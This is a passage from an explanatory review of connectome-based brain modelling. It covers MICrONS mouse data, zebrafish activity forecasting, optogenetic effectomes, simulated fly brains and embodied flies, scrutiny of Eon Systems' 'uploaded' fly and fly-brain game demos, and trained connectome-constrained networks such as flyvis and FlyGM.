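Chemical signals are even harder to track. Researchers have working fluorescent sensors for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, but the mouse brain contains hundreds of peptides.

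### MICrONS: activity and wiring from the same mouse

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that comes fairly close to this. The dataset is the main product of MICrONS, a consortium set up in 2016 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

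The work began at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, with a mouse whose excitatory neurons produced GCaMP. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched about 84 minutes of video per session. Most of the video was ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated scenes, and the rest was moving patterns used in standard vision tests. In every session, the team showed six of the clips ten times each to check that the neurons responded reliably. It also tracked the mouse's running, eye movements and pupil size, which help indicate the animal's state.

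The team recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in total across 14 sessions, each covering only a few depths of the cortex. The neurons were therefore not all recorded simultaneously, although Zanichelli and colleagues describe about 75,000 of them that way. For most pairs of neurons, researchers can compare responses to the same videos but can't tell whether the two cells fired together at a given moment.

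The mouse then travelled to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where technicians preserved the brain and cut the recorded region into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and staff watched the machine around the clock so they could stop it before it spoiled several sections in a row. Five electron microscopes spent about six months imaging 26,652 of the sections, and a group at Princeton aligned the images and traced the cells with software. Problems during cutting and imaging left the volume in two parts.

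The team still had to find each recorded neuron in the electron microscope images. On the last day of recording, it had injected a dye that made the blood vessels visible. People then matched 13,952 excitatory neurons by hand, using the vessels and the arrangement of neighbouring cell bodies as landmarks.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the matched cells to study which neurons connect. They tested an old idea that axons form synapses indiscriminately with whatever dendrites they pass, which would mean that geometry alone explains the wiring. They compared each sending neuron's actual partners with neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but had no synapse with it and, separately, with neurons in the same region that the axon never came near.

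The researchers measured how similarly two neurons responded by correlating their responses to the same videos. To cover more videos than a mouse could watch, they used a digital twin, a network trained on the recordings, to predict responses to 250 new clips. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes this twin. In other mice, they compared the twin's correlations with those measured from real responses.

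Connected neurons responded more alike than the unconnected neurons in either comparison group. This "like-to-like" rule held within the primary visual cortex, within higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. More similar pairs also tended to have larger synapses and more of them. When the team separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds, only similarity in what neurons respond to predicted synapses beyond those that proximity would explain. Neurons that receive input from the same cell were also more similar to one another than the like-to-like rule for pairs would predict.

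Geometry alone therefore doesn't determine this wiring. Within the primary visual cortex, an axon makes only about one synapse for every millimetre of dendrite that runs within 5 micrometres of it. But like-to-like wiring is an average tendency, so a modeller can't use it to determine whether two particular neurons connect. It also doesn't show whether similar responses cause the connections or result from them. Ding and colleagues also trained artificial networks on a simple classification task and found similar wiring patterns. Removing like-to-like connections from these networks hurt performance more than removing random ones, which suggests that the pattern is useful, at least for simple tasks.

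All of this comes from 148 sending neurons and 4,811 receiving neurons in one mouse. There are so few sending neurons because people had to extend the reconstructions of their thin axons by hand. As of January 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, proofreaders had corrected just over 1,700 axons, belonging to roughly 1.4% of the volume's neurons. They had verified about 500,000 connections, or one for every thousand synapses the software had detected. Anyone using the whole volume as a circuit has to rely almost entirely on uncorrected software output.

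### ZAPBench: predicting a fish's brain activity

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues built *ZAPBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts a zebrafish's brain activity from its recent activity. The data comes from about two hours of calcium imaging of a single larva, covering around 70,000 neurons once a second. The team held the fish's head still and recorded from its motor nerves so that the images around it could change as it tried to swim. The fish went through nine visual conditions, including moving stripes, flashes and light from one side. The ninth is held back from training to test whether a model can generalize to a new condition.

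In the companion paper *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025), Immer and colleagues trained a network on the raw video instead of on a separate activity trace for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it beat the trace-based models when both were given only a short stretch of past activity, but did about equally well when both were given a longer one. In the unfamiliar condition, it predicted the next time step better than later ones. Extra training on two other fish did not help, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that data from different fish can't be combined.

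This network predicts activity without any information about the fish's wiring, its body or the images it sees, so the network would not be an emulation even with perfect scores. The group is also mapping the same fish's wiring, so researchers will be able to test whether using the wiring improves a model's predictions.

A similar project in worms suggests how much data pure prediction needs. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly errors fell with more data, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

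### Why recording alone cannot establish cause

A model can predict activity well without revealing which neuron drives which. Suppose neuron B's activity, b, depends on neuron A's activity, a, and on a sensory input, s:

b = w₁a + w₂s

If A follows the input whenever the animal behaves naturally, then a = s and b = (w₁ + w₂)s. The recording determines only the sum of the two weights, so it can't rule out that A has no effect on B. A longer recording of the same behaviour doesn't help. But if an experimenter adds activity u to A alone, B changes by w₁u, which gives w₁.

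A connectome doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it doesn't give the weights. Feedback loops and neurons with many inputs make the ambiguity worse in real circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that accurate emulations will also need experiments that disturb the brain and measure the effects.

The main tool for this is optogenetics. Researchers genetically modify neurons to produce light-sensitive channels or pumps, then use light to switch the cells on or off. In the most precise versions, a hologram directs infrared light at the body of a single neuron. An experimenter stimulates one neuron, records as many others as possible, and repeats this for the next. This produces a map of causal influence, sometimes called an effectome. Like a connectome, it can be written as a grid, but each entry gives the effect that stimulating one neuron had on another. This effect may pass through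 other neurons or through chemicals that spread outside synapses, so an effectome is more than a connectome with connection strengths added. In the worm's head, Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons this way and found that signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring.

The method has the same weaknesses as the recording it depends on. Calcium imaging is too slow to show reliably whether a response came directly from the stimulated cell or through others. The light used for stimulation can interfere with the light used for imaging. In zebrafish, researchers still struggle to stimulate single neurons reliably and usually target whole regions.

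Larger brains also require many more experiments. If each stimulation took 30 seconds and needed ten repeats, a worm's 300 neurons would take 25 hours. A larval zebrafish's 100,000 neurons would take almost a year, although the fish is a larva for only about a month, and a mouse's 70 million would take more than 600 years. Stimulating several neurons at once could shorten this, but a full account must also include how neurons respond to combinations of inputs. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring the input-output function of every neuron in the worm, which they expected to require thousands of hours of experiments.

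For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest an indirect route. Researchers would measure wiring, activity and causal influence together in small animals, learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and apply this to maps of larger brains. This assumes that the relationship between a neuron's behaviour and its structure and molecules carries over between species. The worm is a doubtful starting point, because few of its neurons seem to spike. Larval zebrafish neurons do spike, as mammalian ones do, but the fish's circuits can change within days or even hours, while researchers are still studying them.

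## Running a fly's wiring diagram without training

A connectome lacks physiological parameters, and researchers can't yet measure them for every neuron in a fly. Several groups instead give all the neurons the same standard properties, simulate the measured wiring, and check where the result matches a living fly. Because nobody trains the network to behave correctly, the matches are evidence about the wiring. The mismatches help show which missing parameters matter.

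### From synapse counts to a spiking network

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the model from which most of this work starts. They took 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a female fly's brain and treated each one as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Two equations describe it:

τₘ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

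Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input that its synapses have recently delivered. The term (v₀ − v) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. The input fades faster, with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. If v rises above −45 mV, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 mV and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds. Each neuron that it connects to then receives a jump in g, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds:

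Δg = s × n × 0.275 mV

The connectome supplies n, the number of synapses in the connection. The sign s is +1 if the sending neuron's predicted transmitter is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. All the other constants are the same for every neuron, so neurons in the model differ only in their connections and transmitters.

In the model's equations, a single incoming spike raises the voltage by a peak of 0.16 × Δg after about 9 milliseconds. For one synapse, that peak is about 0.04 mV. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so one spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to fire the neuron by itself. Most connections have only a handful of synapses, so a neuron in the model usually fires only when many inputs arrive close together in time.

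Shiu and colleagues fitted only one constant themselves, the 0.275 mV per synapse, and took the others from earlier studies of flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Shiu's team chose the fitted value so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made one motor neuron of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The model has no spontaneous activity. A neuron stays silent until an experimenter drives it or one of its inputs, so inhibiting it has no effect unless something else is already exciting it.

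Computing power is not much of an obstacle at this scale. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted the whole FlyWire network onto 12 of Intel's brain-inspired chips, where it ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware.

### What the brain model predicted

Shiu and colleagues first tested feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers drove the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 Hz, MN9 fired in every simulation that used the measured connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 that used shuffled strengths. But they had tuned the model's free constant on this same circuit, so the predictions about other neurons are better evidence for the model.

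In the largest test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would fire MN9, and 10 of them did make the proboscis extend. Of the 95 types predicted to do nothing, 4 caused some extension. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but most types have no effect, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding this screen.

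The model correctly predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e suppress feeding unless the sugar signal is strong. This was surprising because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The team also tested the model on antennal grooming, which had not been used to set the free constant. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same grooming neuron, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78, so either group might be expected to activate it. The model predicted that JO-CE would do so strongly and JO-F would not, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons block the signal from JO-F, but nobody has tested that explanation in a fly.

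The errors mostly involved inhibition and neuromodulation. Activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect. The model also did not reproduce the role of a neuron called Usnea, which appears to work through neuropeptides.

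### Adding the nerve cord

The FlyWire map has no nerve cord, so a model built from it can't drive the leg motor neurons. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) instead used the female brain-and-cord map by Bates and colleagues in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Their network has 172,433 neurons, 11.75 million connections and 35.7 million synapses. The neuron count is higher than the map's official total partly because they simulated every cell in the connection list, including about 6,400 that the map labels as glia or other non-neuronal cells. They kept all the constants from Shiu's model and fitted no parameters.

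The team first stimulated 15 pathways whose roles in the fly are already known, and set the criteria for each one beforehand. A pathway "conducts" if stimulating it raises the target's firing above a threshold. The team repeated each test on a rewired control, which gives every neuron random partners. Each neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and the sign and synapse count of each outgoing connection. Such comparisons can be biased. To pass, a pathway had to conduct, lose more than half of its effect in the rewired control, and meet a criterion based on the animal's behaviour.

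| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Met every criterion (7) | Sugar activating MN9; bitter taste suppressing it; the looming detectors LPLC2 activating the escape neuron, alone and together with LC4; the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3; the grooming neuron DNg12 |
| Met them only in part, or after a change to the model (4) | The escape neuron's output (needs an added electrical synapse); the steering neuron DNa01 (needs background activity and works only from the left); the walking neuron DNp09 (needs background activity and has the opposite effect to the expected one); the backward-walking neuron MDN (drives the legs, but the model cannot represent direction) |
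| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; LC4 alone at the standard drive; LC16, which triggers retreat; LC10a, which is involved in courtship |

Whether a pathway conducted depended largely on how much of the target's input it supplied. Among pathways onto a single identified neuron, all those that supplied at least 2% of the neuron's synapses conducted at some level of drive, while the seven that supplied 0.03% or less never did. LPLC2, which supplies 6.5% of the escape neuron's input, made it fire at about 45 Hz. LC4, which supplies 2.2%, had no effect when driven at 40 Hz but made the neuron fire when driven at 80 Hz and above.

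The 2% figure is specific to this model. In its equations, a neuron's response depends on how many synapses deliver spikes and how often, not on what share of the neuron's total input those synapses make up. Minnick and colleagues say the boundary depends on the published values for synaptic strength and firing threshold.

The model's escape pathway fails without electrical synapses, which the map leaves out. In a real fly, the escape neuron, called the giant fibre, triggers take-off by exciting a motor neuron through both electrical synapses (gap junctions) and chemical ones. The map records only 13 chemical synapses between them, counting both sides of the body, and in the model the signal stops there. The researchers added a connection by hand to stand in for the gap junctions. When this connection was worth 52 synapses on each side, or about 4% of the motor neuron's input, the motor neuron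 did not follow the giant fibre, but at 104 it did. At 208 it fired once for every giant fibre spike, as expected if about 160 synapses are enough for a single spike to fire a neuron. The failure at 4% is another reason not to treat 2% as a general threshold.

Two of the seven passes, DNa02 and PFL3, are weaker than they look. They met their criterion because stimulating them on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side. In the simulated body, more drive on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas a living fly turns towards the side where DNa02 is active, because this neuron shortens the strides of the legs there. DNa02 can reduce leg activity only if there is some to reduce. When the team gave every neuron weak random input, DNa02 did lower the drive on its own side, but the reduction narrowly missed the threshold set in advance. The same input pushed the sugar response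 below its threshold.

The sugar response was already weak. MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz when the team drove the sugar neurons at 200 Hz, and not at all at 100 Hz, the rate that Shiu and colleagues had used for calibration. Differences in the software used to detect synapses in the two maps may explain some of this. In the brain-and-cord map, a Kenyon cell, one of the neurons that encode odours, has about 37 outgoing synaptic links, against about 200 in an earlier map of a whole brain. A per-synapse strength fitted to one map may therefore be too low for another.

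### What the wiring contributes to navigation

Minnick and colleagues next connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body that has its own controller for walking. Every 50 milliseconds, fixed rules convert odours and looming objects into firing rates for sensory neurons, and the network's output into movement. The firing of the leg motor neurons sets the size of each leg's steps. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls.

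| Condition | Sources reached, out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Rewired control | 5.80 | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 | 7% |

The team also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them to a body that started facing 30 degrees to one side. The replays reached 2% of an arena's sources on average, while flies that started from the same angle with their senses connected reached 94%. The flies were therefore correcting their course as they went rather than following a route that happened to suit the arena.

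The comparison with the rewired control is harder to interpret, because one of the hand-written rules does much of the steering. This rule compares the odour on the left and right of the head, taken directly from the arena, to find which side the odour is on. The network supplies only one number to this calculation, the valence, which determines whether the fly turns towards or away from the odour, and how sharply. The valence comes from the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours, where Kenyon cells connect to about 100 output neurons. Some of these promote approach and others avoidance. The rule calculates the valence by subtracting the avoidance neurons' spikes from the approach neurons' spikes and rescaling the result.

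In a smaller arena with three sources, the team replaced the valence with a constant of 1.44, close to the intact network's 1.41. Rewired flies then reached 2.55 sources on average, up from 0.10, and flies with no mushroom body reached all three. A constant of 0.7 worked just as well for flies without a mushroom body. Navigation therefore needs a sufficiently positive valence, but the valence need not carry information about where the odour is. Shuffling the wiring leaves the mushroom body almost silent, so the valence falls to 0.11 and the fly mostly ignores the odour.

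This is still a result about the wiring, because signals have to pass from the smell receptors through several layers to the output neurons, and very little gets through in the shuffled network. But it falls far short of showing a fly brain working out how to find food, and Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. The pathway tests and the replay experiment don't depend on the odour rule.

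### Where the smell circuit fails

In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, and different odours activate different sets. In the untuned network, each of two test odours activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. The output neurons fired about 2,400 spikes per presentation whatever the odour.

The main cause is in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. It contains 105 local neurons that the map predicts to be excitatory. In a living fly, these cells spread much of their excitation through electrical synapses, and inhibition dominates overall. The model has no electrical synapses and treats every chemical synapse of these cells as fully excitatory. The local neurons and the neurons that carry odour signals onward therefore excite each other in a loop that continues after the odour has gone. Even with no input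 from the receptors, 67% of Kenyon cells continued to fire. When the team reduced the output of the local neurons to 15% of its original strength, the share of active Kenyon cells fell to a median of 6.8% across eight odours (range 4.9% to 17.2%).

A wrong transmitter label adds to the problem. In a living fly, a large neuron on each side of the brain, called APL, inhibits the Kenyon cells and keeps their activity sparse. The software that predicts transmitters labelled both APL neurons as excitatory, so in the model they excite the Kenyon cells. The map's annotations list the correct transmitter, but the team kept the prediction to test the map as it stands. Correcting the label reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%, which is still far too high.

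The excess activity also disrupts learning. When a fly smells an odour and is punished, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to some of the output neurons. The team added this learning rule to the model. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour source. After six episodes in which the odour came with the punishment signal, none did. But the punishment signal alone had almost the same effect, because the Kenyon cells were firing even without an odour. In the version with weaker local neurons, flies came to avoid the odour only if it had been paired with the punishment signal.

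The result also depends on how the rule calculates the valence. When the team added up the spikes of all the output neurons instead of subtracting avoidance from approach, at least 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the odour.

In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, the independent researcher Asis (2026) had the same problem with the FlyWire map. Eight different odours activated almost identical sets of neurons in the antennal lobe. Asis turned 44 excitatory local neurons into inhibitory ones, but this left only 0.7% of Kenyon cells active, so he also multiplied the strength of their input by eight.

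With these changes and a similar learning rule, punishment reduced the response of the approach neurons to the punished odour from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz, while the response to an unpunished odour changed little. The same simulated brain could then learn to avoid a second odour while keeping most of what it had learned about the first. When Asis used a multiplier of six instead of eight, the learned change was only about half as large. His version also drops every connection of fewer than five synapses, and it fully reproduced only 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu's model. The connectome may explain why learning affects one odour more than another, but how much the model learns still depends on the modeller's choices.

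### Eon Systems' "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to groom dust from its antennae, and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and hopes to eventually simulate a human one.

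Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The brain is essentially Shiu's published model (Shiu is now the company's head of engineering), and the body is NeuroMechFly. Virtual dust activates touch neurons, and contact with food activates taste neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds at a time, and the developers then use the activity of a few neurons to control the body. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord.

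The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. In the video, the equivalent of the engine is software trained to imitate real flies, which turns a few signals into coordinated leg movements. The developers set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They also fed in activity from a model of the fly's visual system, which other researchers had built from the connectome and trained on a task. They call this input "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

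The wiring therefore linked taste and touch to the neurons that trigger feeding and grooming, a link Shiu and colleagues had already demonstrated without a body. Trained controllers produced the realistic movement. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that NeuroMechFly could already walk and groom before anyone attached this brain to it. EPFL, the Swiss university that developed the body model, had also shown it navigating towards an odour while avoiding obstacles, so viewers can't tell from the video alone how much the brain model adds.

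A rewired control would help to answer this, but Eon's account doesn't report one. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, says that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington presented a simulation of a worm's nervous system connected to a fly's body. They had used reinforcement learning to train a decoder between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The fly walked, so a decoder with enough freedom can evidently produce realistic walking even from the nervous system of an animal without legs.

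Brunton's result doesn't apply to Eon's fly in every detail. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the brain to the body, but Eon Systems describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. According to The Decoder, at the time of the announcement the company had published the code for the brain but not for its connection to the body, so outsiders couldn't check how the two were joined. Minnick and colleagues avoided a trained interface for this reason, although their fly also relies on NeuroMechFly's walking controller.

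In an announcement reprinted by Human Progress, Eon says that Shiu's model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the score on the 106 cell types, but the paper gives 91% for all its predictions. The model also doesn't clearly qualify as even a minimal brain emulation. Its original 127,400 neurons are about 91% of those in the map, which is between the two thresholds Zanichelli and colleagues give, and it treats every cell type as having the same electrical properties. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon also says the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

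### Fly brains that play video games

Within days of the male fly map's publication in September 2026, developers had connected simulations of it to video games. According to ilSoftware.it, Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game *Doom* converts the picture's brightness and colour into input for visual neurons, then converts the resulting activity into moving, turning and shooting. Because flies have no neurons for firing a gun, Wormuth had to decide which activity would count as a shot. Gizmodo describes a similar project by Jessica Paquette, in which Super Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

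Wormuth's simulation also stimulates two dopamine neurons whenever the player takes damage, to see whether the network will learn. A model like Shiu's has fixed connections, so it can't learn from this signal unless the developer adds a learning rule, as Asis and Minnick's team did.

Patrick Mineault, the neuroscientist who led *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, looked at the demos whose code he could find. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he concludes that most of them lack a full loop from sensation to movement. In *Beat Saber*, players slash at blocks in time with music. The developer of the fly version said it was overtrained on one track, didn't work on others and made little use of what was on the screen. A system like this can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. In other projects, developers trained a flexible program to interpret the network's activity, or used training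 to change the connections themselves. Mineault says the connectome is then irrelevant, though he welcomes the public interest.

Developers could test their demos by rewiring the network, repeating any training, and comparing the scores. If the rewired version plays equally well, the fly's particular wiring isn't responsible for the performance.

### Why the worm is not an easier case

The simple threshold model that works fairly well for flies is a poor fit for the worm *C. elegans*, because so few of the worm's neurons seem to spike. Modellers need to know more about how each cell responds to its inputs, even though the worm's nervous system is tiny and its connectome was mapped decades ago. OpenWorm, an open project, is trying to simulate the whole animal, and a later model called BAAIWorm connects simulated worm neurons to a body and an environment.

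*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes one such model of a worm's brain, body and environment as covering a specific kind of behaviour, not as a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

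## Training artificial networks built on a connectome

The untrained fly models give every neuron the same properties, and some of their circuits fail because those properties are wrong. Several groups instead build networks whose units connect only where the connectome has synapses, then train them on a task to learn the parameters the connectome doesn't specify.

The usual training algorithm is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the network's error, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For tasks with no single correct answer, such as walking, developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected.

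A network built on the fly's connectome can be useful to neuroscientists if its units come to respond as the fly's neurons do, or to AI developers if it learns a task better than a network with different wiring.

### A trained model of the fly's motion vision

The best-known example is flyvis, which Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) describe in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. It models the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The neurons belong to 64 types, or 65 if one giant cell, which the team modelled as two separate compartments, counts twice. Many neurons this early in the visual system don't spike, so each model neuron has a continuously varying voltage V:

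τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Vʳᵉˢᵗ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ + eᵢ

sᵢⱼ = α × σ × N × f(Vⱼ)

Here e is the input from light, which only the photoreceptors receive, and s is the input from each connected neuron. As in Shiu's model, each connection has a synapse count, N, and a sign, σ. The function f passes on only positive voltages. Training sets the time constant τ and the resting voltage for each of the 65 types, and the strength of a single synapse, α, for each of 604 pairs of connected types. That makes 65 + 65 + 604 = 734 parameters.

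Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many parameters they would have had to learn with fewer assumptions:

| Assumption added | Parameters to learn |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| Each of the eye's 721 columns has the same circuit | 3.0 million |
| Neurons connect only to nearby columns | 385,000 |
| Only the observed pairs of cell types connect | about 55,000 |
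| Connection strength is proportional to synapse count | 734 |

The first and largest reduction doesn't require a connectome, since convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition, also apply the same small circuit at every position in an image. The connectome provides the last two steps, which together reduce the number about 500-fold.

The team trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion at each point in an image. The training videos were 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel*, converted to greyscale and sampled at 721 points to imitate a fly's eye. A small second network, the decoder, estimated the flow from the neurons' activity at a single moment. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, which the decoder couldn't do, so the fly network had to. Gradient descent adjusted both networks together.

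The team used no recordings of neural activity in training. Besides the wiring map, it used gene-expression data on which transmitters and receptors each cell type makes to determine the sign of most connections (excitatory or inhibitory). It guessed the signs for the minority of cell types without such data.

### How well flyvis matches a living fly

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network, concentrated on the ten with the lowest error, and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Many neurons in this pathway respond mainly when light gets brighter or mainly when it gets darker, and experimenters had established which for 32 cell types. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the fly's two main families of motion detectors, T4 and T5, respond to moving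 bright edges and moving dark edges respectively. They made some errors, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes in a cell type called Tm4.

When the team gave the network random parameters and trained only the decoder, the network still predicted brightness preferences accurately, but its predictions about direction were poor. The brightness score of 32 out of 32 is therefore mainly evidence about the wiring and the signs. Networks that had to learn the signs lost this accuracy. Without synapse counts, trained networks could still identify which cells detect direction, but not which direction each one prefers. Networks built only from which cell types connect, without the individual connections, gave poor predictions overall.

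The 50 versions also differed in how their T4c cells responded to motion. In a living fly, these cells respond to upward motion. In some versions they did the same, in others they preferred downward motion, and in a third group they had no preference. The average errors of the three groups on the optic-flow task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error of the correct group was less than 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite preference. Good performance is therefore only a weak sign that a network works as the fly does. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) likewise warns that single versions can depart from known biology.

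Lappalainen and colleagues tested when the method should work by building artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits and treating them as brains with known connectomes. They trained copies with the same connections and measured how closely the copies' activity matched the originals'. The median correlation between corresponding neurons was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 at 80%, because a dense network can solve the task in many more ways. Adding even noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Brains are sparsely connected, and synapse counts provide rough estimates of connection strength, so both findings suggest the method should work for the fly.

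None of this makes flyvis a better vision system. The team trained ordinary convolutional networks, with 414,666 parameters each, to estimate the lowest error flyvis could reach. *FlyHack* (2026) compares flyvis with convolutional networks of several sizes, but they also differ in other ways, such as feedback loops, so it can't isolate the effect of the wiring.

Other projects aim more directly at engineering. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) keeps a core based on the fly's visual circuit and changes the input and output stages for each task. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) trains a network with the fly's wiring to recognise colours and shapes and to compare quantities. According to that paper, the measured wiring outperforms a range of randomised networks with the same numbers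 of neurons and synapses, which is an easier test than outperforming an architecture that engineers designed for vision.

### A whole fly brain as a controller for walking

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the entire FlyWire map in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. Their controller, FlyGM, moves flybody, a physics simulation of a fly's body.

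At each time step the body produces 1,253 numbers, which describe its joints, its contacts with the ground, the path it should follow and what its two eyes see. An encoder compresses these to 32 numbers and sends the same 32 to every sensory neuron. Each neuron in the network has a state that also consists of 32 numbers. If H is the table of all these states, the network updates it in two stages:

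M = WH

Hᵥ(new) = f(Mᵥ, ηᵥ)

Each entry of the wiring matrix W is the number of excitatory synapses from one neuron to another minus the number of inhibitory ones, so M gives each neuron the weighted sum of its partners' states. A small network f, the same for all neurons, then computes the new state of neuron v from this sum and from ηᵥ, a trainable description of the neuron that stands in for properties such as excitability. A decoder turns the states of the brain's output neurons into 59 commands for the body.

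This model is much less faithful to a real fly than flyvis is. Taste neurons and photoreceptors receive the same input, and the FlyWire map doesn't include the nerve cord, so the decoder has to replace it.

Jin and colleagues first trained FlyGM to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already walk, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They trained three alternatives the same way: a rewired control, a completely random graph of the same size, and a conventional four-layer network. The table shows how many degrees the simulated fly's orientation strayed from its target.

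| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning, 4 rad/s | Turning, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired control | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Conventional network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The paper mainly compares the first and third rows. In the fastest turn, FlyGM's error is 39% lower than the rewired control's. But FlyGM used synapse counts and signs, whereas all the connections in the rewired control had the same strength. The fair comparison is with the second row, where the advantage in that turn shrinks to 19%. Across the four conditions, the advantage ranges from 19% to 37%, so the fly's wiring does seem to help in this setting.

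The controls don't show which feature of the wiring helps. Shuffling neurons' partners across the whole brain destroys the wiring's fine detail, its division into regions, and its routes from the senses to the output neurons. If the regions and routes explain the result, a developer could copy a rough block diagram of the brain and ignore the connectome. A control that shuffled connections only within cell types would help distinguish the effect of the fine detail from that of these broader features.

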